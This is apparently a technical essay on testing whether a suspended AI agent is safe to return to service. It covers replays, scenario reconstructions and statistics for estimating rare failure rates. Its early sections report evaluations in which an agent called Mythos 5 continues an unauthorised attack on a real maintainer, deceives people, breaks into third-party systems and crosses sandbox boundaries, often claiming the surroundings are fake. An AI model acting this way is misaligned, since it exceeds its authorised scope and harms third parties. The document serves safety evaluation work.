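Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed that run for AISI. When an agent's history grows too long, the software has the model summarise it and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. The researchers made such a summary from the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 edits clarifying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. One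 edit excluded the maintainer from the authorised targets, and another warned of consequences for real people. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no edits to 16, with up to 50 turns per run in a simulated environment.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples with all 16 edits, so the context failure rate is at least 86% at 95% confidence. When the researchers added a section expressly prohibiting the attack, the model still continued in 3 of 25 samples (interval 2.5% to 31%). Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparation for a harmful action as continuing. The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the 25 out of 25 result measures how often the model carries on with a plan it finds in its own notes. The model might form such a plan much less often.

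Anthropic's flat statement stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route in every resample, while AISI's prohibition did not always stop the attack on the maintainer. The incidents were different, but so were the ages of the messages. Anthropic's statement was in the latest tool output, whereas AISI's prohibition could be up to 50 turns old. The scope reminder became less effective as it aged, so one would expect an older prohibition to work less reliably.

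The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point. With about four edits in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared showed a similar gap between answers and actions when asked whether a real person would come to harm, but the gap was clear in only three when they were asked whether the maintainer was real. Even entirely correct answers in an interview are therefore weak evidence for returning a suspended agent to service.

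### How wide the disposition is

An operator who finds a high failure rate in the incident's context also has to test the agent in similar contexts to learn whether blocking the original one would be enough.

Anthropic rebuilt the exercise as capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Its successors took such actions much less often. The tendency also appeared outside cybersecurity. In software and data tasks that required probing or crossing the boundary of the sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain the agent), Mythos 5 attempted a crossing in 59% of runs.

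The disposition had limits. Anthropic also built a simplified version of another 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Mythos 5 never carried out that attack. Under the instructions, exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count as solving the task, which may have removed the reason to try.

AISI measured more systematically how broad the disposition is. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) first reported the evaluation, and Järviniemi and colleagues then compared eight models. An automated pipeline wrote 100 different scenarios. Each gives the model a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. A second model simulates everything the agent interacts with. The researchers recorded how far each run got through five stages, from investigating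 an outside party to attempting to deliver malicious code to it. The table gives the share of runs that reached the last stage.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
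| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Blocking the context of the original incident would not be enough for Mythos 5, which failed in 60% of runs across a hundred different scenarios. In the other 40%, the model's reasoning mostly referred to obstacles, such as failing to create an account, so those runs are not mainly a sign of restraint. The failure rate could be higher where the attack is easier.

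The last column also shows that the two zeros have different explanations. Opus 5.5 mainly treated the attack as wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mainly found it impractical. With better tools, GPT-5.5 might therefore fail at a rate well above zero, even if it were no more willing to attack. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because 153 of its 200 runs exhausted the model's context limit before reaching the planned number of turns. Test recognition makes the low rates of the newer Claude models harder to interpret, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning usually described its tool results as fabricated.

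An average over scenarios can hide the same distinction as an average over service runs. Mythos 5's 60% could mean a rate near 60% in every scenario, or nearly 100% in sixty of them and nearly zero in the other forty. In the second case, an operator might be able to find and block a feature those sixty share. AISI ran Mythos 5 five times on each scenario, which is enough to tell these patterns apart. All five runs would have the same outcome in only about 9% of scenarios if the rate were 60% everywhere, but in almost all of them if the outcome depended almost entirely on the scenario.

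### How replay rates go wrong

Repeated draws from the same starting point resemble one another, so they carry less information than their number suggests. Anthropic notes this about its follow-up questions, where more samples from the same steps would have added little precision. Statisticians handle the problem with an effective sample size:

effective number of draws = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of draws, m is the number from each starting point, and ρ is the correlation between two draws from the same point. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the operator can run 1,000 resamples. Taking 100 draws from each of 10 points gives about as much information as 20 independent draws, while taking 10 from each of 100 points gives about as much as 180. If the operator cares about only one exact point, all 1,000 draws should come from there and no correction is necessary. But a return decision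 almost never depends on one exact point, because the agent will not meet the same transcript again.

A replay also includes the steps the agent took before the starting point. Anthropic cautions that some misbehaviour in its resamples may continue harmful behaviour already present in the transcript. A high failure rate from a late starting point therefore shows that the agent seldom stops misbehaving once it has started, which matters when deciding how much monitoring it needs, but it does not show how often the agent starts.

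Rebuilt scenarios avoid that problem, but the model playing the surroundings can affect the result. Anthropic calls this model the auditor. It actively tried to draw out misbehaviour, and the company expects that a fixed environment would have produced rates below 82%. The agent may also recognise that the surroundings are invented. In every severely harmful run, Mythos 5's reasoning correctly described the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such runs as important evidence, because models gave the same justification in the real incidents, where it was false. That seems right for Mythos 5, though an agent with no record of mistaking real systems for simulated ones would deserve more benefit of the doubt.

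An automated grader usually decides whether each replay counts as a failure, and even a small grading error rate matters when the true failure rate may be tiny. Suppose a grader catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag about 1% of Agent A's replays, nearly all of them wrongly, and 76% of Agent B's. A flagged replay would then favour B by about 75 to 1, instead of the 8,000 to 1 a perfect grader would give. Having a person read every flagged run recovers most of the lost evidence with little effort. Anthropic read flagged outputs but could not check every verdict by hand, and it is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, because a grader's errors partly cancel in a comparison.

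The definition of harm matters as much as the grader's accuracy. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 went ahead on the next turn in about 77% of resamples from the step where it had committed to its plan. In another, which ran for five turns from the same step, it acted outside the exercise in about 45%. The experiments presumably counted different actions. An operator with a tolerable rate in mind should write down which actions count as harmful before the first replay.

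Provocation, momentum and false alarms tend to inflate the failure rate, but an incomplete reconstruction can hide failures. If the operator thinks there is an even chance that the rebuilt scenario lacks whatever triggers Agent B, then B has at least an even chance of passing every replay, and even a thousand clean replays favour A by no more than 2 to 1. A repeated failure would still be strong evidence against A. The risk of omitting the trigger is smallest when resampling one step from an unedited transcript, since the model receives exactly what it received before. For a rebuilt scenario, the best safeguard is to run the agent there before making any repair. If it fails as it did in the incident, the scenario contains a trigger, and clean runs after the repair will be some evidence that the repair worked.

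## How many clean runs are enough

A common rule in agent software lets an agent take a kind of action unsupervised once a person has approved ten such actions without a problem. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, point out that ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence. An agent that fails one time in four would pass this test about 6% of the time. The number of clean runs an operator should require depends on the harm they count, the unit they count it in, the rate they will tolerate and the confidence they want, all of which they should choose before testing.

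### Choices before the first run

Rarer harms take longer to rule out, so the choice of harm largely determines the length of the test. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that they were no worse than American drivers. In 2013 those drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Showing this would take 275 million miles without a death, 3.9 million without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. An operator can shorten a test by counting a milder and more common event, such as any unauthorised deletion instead of the loss of a production database. But the operator can infer the risk of the severe harm from the result only if they know roughly how often the milder event leads to it.

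The unit matters because a failure rate that looks small per action can be large per run. If an agent takes 50 actions in each run and one action in 1,000 is harmful, about 5% of its runs include a harmful action. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives a more extreme example. If a flight computer handles ten inputs a second and its chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must stay below one in a billion, it can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a quadrillion.

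Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest stating the requirement for flight controls per flight instead of per hour, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. For the same reason, the run is the natural unit for an agent that does separate tasks. A customer may still prefer to know the risk per year. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs, a customer who relies on the agent for 1,000 runs a year has about a 10% chance of suffering the harm that year.

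A tolerable rate can come from the amount of harm the operator is prepared to accept:

expected harm per year = failure rate × runs per year × average harm per failure

Suppose an agent makes a million runs a year, each failure costs $50,000 on average, and the operator will accept an expected loss of $500,000 a year. That allows ten failures a year, so the tolerable rate is 1 in 100,000. If the agent's use grows to ten million runs a year, the rate has to fall to 1 in a million to keep the expected loss the same. Littlewood and Strigini use this reasoning to defend an aircraft requirement of one failure per billion hours, which can look absurdly strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over its 30-year life.

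The formula treats ten losses of $50,000 and one of $500,000 as equally bad. An operator who could survive the first but not the second needs a separate, stricter limit for the larger loss.

Another way to choose the rate is to compare the agent with whoever did the work before. If human staff make the same mistake once in 20,000 tasks, a tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000 could keep out an agent that would do less harm than the staff. Human baselines are hard to establish, however. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, and that many injuries and crashes go unreported. The public may also expect an agent to do better than people. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, on how much safer driverless cars would have to be than human drivers: "A ratio of ten-to-one is nowhere near good enough."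 They think it plausible that the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers.

A human baseline seems a reasonable minimum when the agent does the same work at the same scale as a human. A stricter limit makes sense for an agent with many copies, because a shared disposition can do harm in many places before anyone notices, whereas human employees tend to make different mistakes.

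The confidence level limits the consumer's risk. At 95%, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the tolerable limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 95% figure is a convention, and Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% when testing components. An operator whose agent could do irreversible damage has a good reason to ask for 99%, which takes about one and a half times as many runs as 95%.

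### The zero-failure test

In the simplest test, the operator runs the agent n times and returns it to service only if every run is clean. If the failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The operator wants this chance to be no greater than 1 − confidence when p equals the tolerable rate. Taking logarithms gives the number of runs:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

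Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) clean runs. The numerator is about −3.0, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Equivalently, after n clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Tolerable rate | Clean runs at 50% confidence | Clean runs at 95% | Clean runs at 99% | Runs at 95% if one failure is allowed |
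|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,400 |

At 95% confidence, allowing one failure raises the required number of runs from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, and allowing two raises it to about 6.3/p. The operator must set this allowance before testing begins. Suppose an operator plans for 2,995 clean runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,740 runs as if one failure had been allowed from the start. An agent that fails at exactly the tolerable rate now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Tests designed to allow early stopping or extension need their own rules.

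Missed failures raise the requirement too: a grader that notices only half of them doubles it.

### Safe agents that fail the test

A zero-failure test protects the public well but rejects many agents that deserve to pass. If the test requires 2,995 clean runs, an agent whose failure rate is half the tolerable 0.1% passes only about 22% of the time, and an agent at a tenth of the tolerable rate passes about 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent needs a failure rate about 1/58 of the tolerable rate.

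Operators can reduce this producer's risk by running a longer test and allowing more failures. For a tolerable rate of 0.1%, a test of about 19,400 runs that allows up to 12 failures gives an agent at the limit a 5% chance of passing and an agent at half the limit about an 82% chance. This test needs six and a half times as many runs as one that allows no failures. A board that has just suspended an agent for one harmful action may also find it hard to approve a test that the agent can pass with 12 more harmful actions, even though the longer test is less likely to fail a safe agent and no more likely to pass an agent at the limit.

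It is easy to plan a test that is too short for this purpose. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sizes a test so that the margin of error around the measured rate fits below the limit. For an agent expected to fail at half of a 0.1% limit, its formula gives about 7,700 runs. But the measured rate will land above the expected one about half the time, which pushes the margin of error past the limit, so such an agent has only an even chance of passing.

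Kalra and Paddock calculate how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. If the cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile, 5 billion miles would give a 50% chance of demonstrating this at 95% confidence. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% better, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

### Runs that depend on one another

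These figures assume that the runs are independent and that their contexts come from the service profile. Testers usually write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times. The correction for repeated draws in a replay applies here too, with scenarios in place of starting points. It divides the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. For 30 scenarios run 100 times each with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. If all of them are clean, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 5%, not 0.1%. More repeats would hardly help, because the effective number of runs cannot exceed 60 with 30 scenarios and this correlation.

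A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for ordinary task success. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times per question and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieving facts from several documents. They also show that a fixed number of runs is best spread across as many tasks as possible. In their example, four runs of each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs of each of 10 tasks.

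The correlation for a rare harm may be quite different, and a test in which every run is clean gives no estimate of it, because the results do not vary. The correlation depends on the kind of agent. For the three agents that each fail once in 10,000 runs overall, it is close to the failure rate in the bad context. The table compares 3,000 runs spread over 30 scenarios, chosen at random from the service profile, with 3,000 runs that each use a different scenario.

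| Agent | Correlation between runs of one scenario | What the 3,000 runs are worth with 30 scenarios | Chance of no failures, 30 scenarios | Chance of no failures, 3,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails rarely everywhere | 0 | 3,000 | 74% | 74% |
| C: fails 2% of the time in one context | 0.02 | about 1,000 | 88% | 74% |
| B: fails 80% of the time in one context | 0.8 | 37 | 99.6% | 74% |

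Repeating a few scenarios is therefore most misleading for an agent with a strong persistent disposition. Agent B passes almost every time because the 30 scenarios almost never include the context in which it fails.

Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by several AI developers. OpenAI's results came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's denominator counted challenges, each attempted 30 times, and Google's Gemini report used between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge. None of these counts can simply replace n in the zero-failure formula. A reported 0% with no denominator is even weaker evidence, because it may be a small failure rate rounded down.

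Runs can also depend on the runs just before them, for instance when one agent leaves behind files or accounts that the next one finds. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study this with a model that has two parameters: x, the failure rate, and λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n clean tests in a row is

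(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 0.9, failures come in clusters of ten on average. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% then has a 74% chance of passing the 2,995-run test, compared with 5% if its failures were independent. If λ is 1, every later test has the same result as the first. An agent whose failure rate is just above 1 in 10,000 then has a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

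No sensible assessor believes that tests are correlated to that degree, but even a small chance of correlation can undermine confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao consider assessors who want a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a target once set for a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The assessors think there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated and a 5% chance that they are negatively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, the assessors' confidence that the system meets the target rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

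The fall is understandable because any system with a failure rate above zero should eventually fail if the tests are independent. After a very large number of clean tests, the assessor has to seriously consider that the tests may be too easy or that whoever checks the results may be missing failures.

Salako and Zhao's result is a worst case, because their method places the assessor's doubts where they most weaken the conclusion. It also leaves out the possibility that the failure rate is exactly zero. In their preliminary results, allowing for that possibility brings the cautious and ordinary calculations much closer together. A rate of exactly zero is hard to defend for an agent that samples its actions, unless its permissions make the harmful action impossible. An operator with a very long clean record should therefore spend some effort checking the test itself, for example by planting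 known failures to see whether the graders find them.

### Rates too low to test

Some failure rates are too low to demonstrate by testing, even if the tests are perfectly independent. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means one failure every ten billion hours on average. The first failure would take an average of more than a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. To reasonably limit the risks of both accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one, the test must run until three failures occur, which would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies.

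Looking at road deaths, Kalra and Paddock similarly conclude that developers cannot show by test-driving alone that self-driving cars are safe enough to release. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. For injuries, the same fleet would need only two months to complete the zero-failure test, so the argument applies to rare harms rather than to all road testing.

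Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that a system with a clean record will keep running without failure. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance of it surviving a further period t after a clean period t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure.

The same formula works approximately for runs, and it shows that the numbers in the earlier table give less assurance than they might seem to. Suppose an agent passes a test of 2,995 clean runs and returns to service as 1,000 copies that each make ten runs a day. With no other information, the chance of a first day without failures is 2,995/12,995, or 23%. The test is still sound, because the 0.1% failure rate it allows would produce ten failures a day on average across 10,000 runs. The operator would be wrong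 to choose a tolerable rate without considering the volume of work.

How far these arguments apply to AI agents depends on the failure rate required. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If an input arrives once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough even for their one-in-a-billion requirement. Operators can also test agents faster than real time by running many copies at once and skipping the idle time between tasks. If 100 copies each finish a run every five minutes, they complete 29,956 runs in about 25 hours, enough to support a rate of 1 in 10,000. For a rate of one in a billion, the same copies would need about 285 years, unless the operator uses an estimator that needs fewer runs.

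Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after two decades and found that their basic message still held. They objected to being credited with a fixed numerical limit, because what testing can support depends on the system and the budget. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but that this made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulated environment and the judging of results can be trusted. The same doubts apply to an agent that passes 30,000 simulated runs in a day.

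### What other evidence can add

The natural reply to these arguments is that engineers have more than test results to go on. They also know how they designed and built the system, and that knowledge can supply a prior. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor who is 95% confident that a system contains no faults, and then sees n clean hours, can expect about 10n more. Without the prior, the assessor would have only an even chance of seeing another n. Aircraft makers rely on this kind of confidence when they certify software whose required failure rate is far too low to demonstrate by testing.

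Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the usual sources of prior confidence are strong enough. One source is a good record with earlier products, but if a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their analysis it does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In one of their examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must already believe the system has that chance before testing starts.

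Redundancy can also support a claim of a very low failure rate, but only if joint failures are rare enough. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action once in 1,000 runs and a monitor misses one attempt in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, which is valid only if the monitor misses no more than one in 1,000 of the attempts this agent actually makes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Moderate testing cannot confirm that joint failures are rare enough, because demonstrating a one-in-a-million rate takes about three million runs, as it does for any other failure of that rate.

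The reply is even weaker for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplier of ten depends on a thorough understanding of how the system works. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and cannot inspect its workings in enough detail. They prefer to surround the AI with simpler components that engineers can analyse. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao add that testing is futile if an assessor starts with too little confidence, because even favourable results will eventually lower that confidence. An assessor has little reason to start with high confidence in an agent that has just done serious harm.

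A suspended agent's service record is strong prior evidence. An agent with one failure in 100,000 checked runs has an upper limit of 1 in 18,000 on its overall failure rate. If no repair has changed the agent since, another 30,000 clean runs from the same service profile would only lower that limit to about 1 in 23,000. The record is much weaker evidence about the incident's context, which may have come up only once.

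The operator will therefore usually learn more from clean runs in contexts like that of the incident. If the tolerable rate in any identifiable context is 1%, the test needs 299 clean runs. Agent B would almost certainly fail within the first few runs, and Agent C would pass only about 0.2% of the time. Each would have a 5% chance of passing a test of 29,956 runs drawn from the service profile. Agent A would pass the shorter test 97% of the time, which is the right result if its overall rate is acceptable. The operator should build as many different versions of the context as possible for the 299 runs.

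## Estimating probabilities too small to count

When a test run ends without harm, the operator learns only that the harm did not happen that time. But at every step the model computed a probability for each token it could have produced, including those it almost never picks. Some methods use these probabilities to estimate failure rates that would take years to measure by ordinary sampling. Others estimate those rates using the stages a run passes through as it approaches harm.

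Operators need such estimates for two purposes. They may want to know how likely the harm is for a given input (the context failure rate), or how bad the worst input will be as the number of inputs grows from a thousand in testing to millions in service.

Small failure rates are common even in models that look safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

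### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that the agent produces output x in a given context, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it is not. The context failure rate is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all outputs. Now take a second model that produces the same output with probability q(x), and multiply and divide by q(x):

failure rate = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The last expression is an average over outputs drawn from the second model, which statisticians call the proposal. An experimenter can therefore build a proposal that often produces harmful outputs, draw from it, and count each harmful output by its weight, p(x)/q(x), instead of as 1. The formula holds as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the agent can.

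Suppose an agent deletes a database once in 10,000 attempts, usually by running a clean-up script and sometimes by issuing the delete command directly. The table gives two proposals for estimating that rate.

| Outcome | Agent's probability | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by script | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 8 |
| Deletion by command | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
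| No deletion | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.49999 | 2 |

About 500 of 1,000 draws from the balanced proposal will be deletions, each with a weight of 0.0002. The sum of these weights divided by 1,000 is about 0.0001, which is the true rate, and the standard error is about 3% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million runs to match this precision.

The lopsided proposal deletes the database just as often, but almost always by direct command. In 99% of experiments with 1,000 draws, the script never appears. The estimate is then about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate, yet its standard error still appears to be 3%. In the other 1%, a single draw with a weight of 8 usually raises the estimate to about 80 times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many experiments equals the true rate, but an operator who runs one experiment will almost certainly get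 an estimate that is too low, with a misleadingly small standard error.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and give a formula for its cost. With N draws,

variance of the estimate / (true rate)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

r is the share of draws that are harmful, and D measures how much the proposal's mix of harmful outputs differs from the agent's. Both proposals in the table have an r of about 0.5, but D is zero for the balanced one and about 32,000 for the lopsided one, so the lopsided proposal's true standard error is about 800% of the rate. An experimenter can easily measure r but not D, because the largest contributions to D come from outputs that the proposal hardly ever produces. The proposal should therefore produce the same mix of harmful outputs as the agent, but more often, rather than be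 as harmful as possible.

Angell and colleagues build their proposals with activation steering, which changes a model's internal numerical state as it runs. They compare the model's states on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, find a direction associated with refusal, and partly remove it. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they can blend the steered and original models' probabilities at each token or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. With 1,000 draws per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws.

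That check does not extend to much lower rates. Ten thousand ordinary samples give little information about a rate far below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harm. The paper nevertheless lists estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². For Qwen2.5-7B, one estimate is exactly zero, although a rewording of the same request has an estimated 14% chance of a harmful answer. Harm may be extremely unlikely with the original wording, or the proposal may have missed it.

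Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. They trained the proposal by adjusting the model's weights. For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, they repeatedly estimated probabilities, using 128 draws each time. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is impressive for so few draws, but too imprecise for an operator whose agent is close to the tolerable rate.

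An operator can also create under-coverage by widening the definition of harm after drawing the samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model writes a toxic story, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. Angell and colleagues' method was within about 3% of the reference value under the original definition, but under the widest definition it gave 0.00012 when the reference was 0.00029, because its proposal distribution favoured stories that met the original definition. If an incident review adds a new kind of harm, the operator should therefore draw new samples.

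### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids the need for a second model by breaking one rare event into a series of more common ones. It requires a score, s, that measures how close a run came to harm. If harm means that s reaches τ, and L₁, L₂ and so on are rising levels below τ, then

P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ given s ≥ the last level)

The experimenter makes 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and sets the first level at the lowest of those scores. The experimenter then makes small random changes to the inputs of these 100 runs to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that takes a run below the level. The top 100 of these 1,000 runs set the second level in the same way, and the process repeats until the runs reach the harm. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes six steps of 10% each and 5,500 runs in total. Ordinary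 sampling would need a million runs on average to produce the event once.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies splitting to ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only prompts and responses. It estimates the probability of runaway responses of at least 20,000 tokens and, in the open-weight models, of near-total repetition. For Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the responses at each stage reached the next length level (878, 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens), and 33.5% of the last group reached 20,000. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 responses, and ordinary sampling of that many would have produced about one runaway response.

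The method can stop after 200 responses, the smallest number mentioned in the paper's abstract, only when at least 20 of them show the behaviour. Ordinary sampling is enough to estimate the probability of a behaviour that common. In four settings where the researchers could compare the two methods, the average of five estimates fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They make no claim about the method's accuracy for much rarer events.

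Response length is a convenient score because a 15,000-token response is closer to 20,000 tokens than a 500-token one. Destructive actions, such as deleting important data, seldom have such a measure, and a harmless run may not show how close the agent came to causing harm. Yang and colleagues note that the ideal score would be the probability that the run will still end in harm, but computing that probability at the start of the run is the original estimation problem. *SCARCE* (2026) tries to learn a score for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, from the internal states of a model trained to detect unsafe content.

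Liu and colleagues instead split unfinished outputs, which makes the estimate less sensitive to a poor score. Suppose 10 of 1,000 half-finished runs look risky. The experimenter replaces the 1,000 with 500 copies drawn from the ordinary runs and 500 drawn from the risky ones. The 500 risky copies still represent 1% of runs, so each has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If 50 of them end in harm and no ordinary run does, the estimate is 50 × 0.00002, or 1 in 1,000. Without copying, the experimenter would have expected only one of the 1,000 runs to end in harm.

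This estimator is unbiased however the experimenter groups the runs, but poor grouping makes it less efficient than ordinary sampling. Liu and colleagues tested it on a prompt that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Grouping runs by the model's internal states at first and by a toxicity score later required about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone required 2.6 times as many, because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its opening words. Even with the best grouping, a single experiment of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of about 1.6 times the true probability. The 4% error that the paper reports for that grouping is for the average of 40 experiments.

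*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that repeatedly changes parts of existing outputs and favours changes that raise a score. When Yang and colleagues tried this on events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none. Small changes may never lead from an ordinary output to a harmful one that looks quite different.

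### When the chance is in the inputs

Angell and colleagues fix the input and study randomness in the output. The earlier *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies randomness in the input instead. The model receives random strings of tokens and always picks its most likely next token, and the quantity to estimate is the probability that it picks one particular token. This is closer to the problem of Agent B, whose harm depends mostly on meeting a rare context, than to that of Agent A, whose harm is always an unlikely sample.

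Wu and Hilton tried two approaches. With importance sampling, they searched for inputs that produce the token and weighted the results to correct for the search. With activation extrapolation, they used the model's internal states on ordinary inputs to estimate how often a state would be extreme enough to produce the token. The second approach can give an estimate even if nobody finds an input that produces the token.

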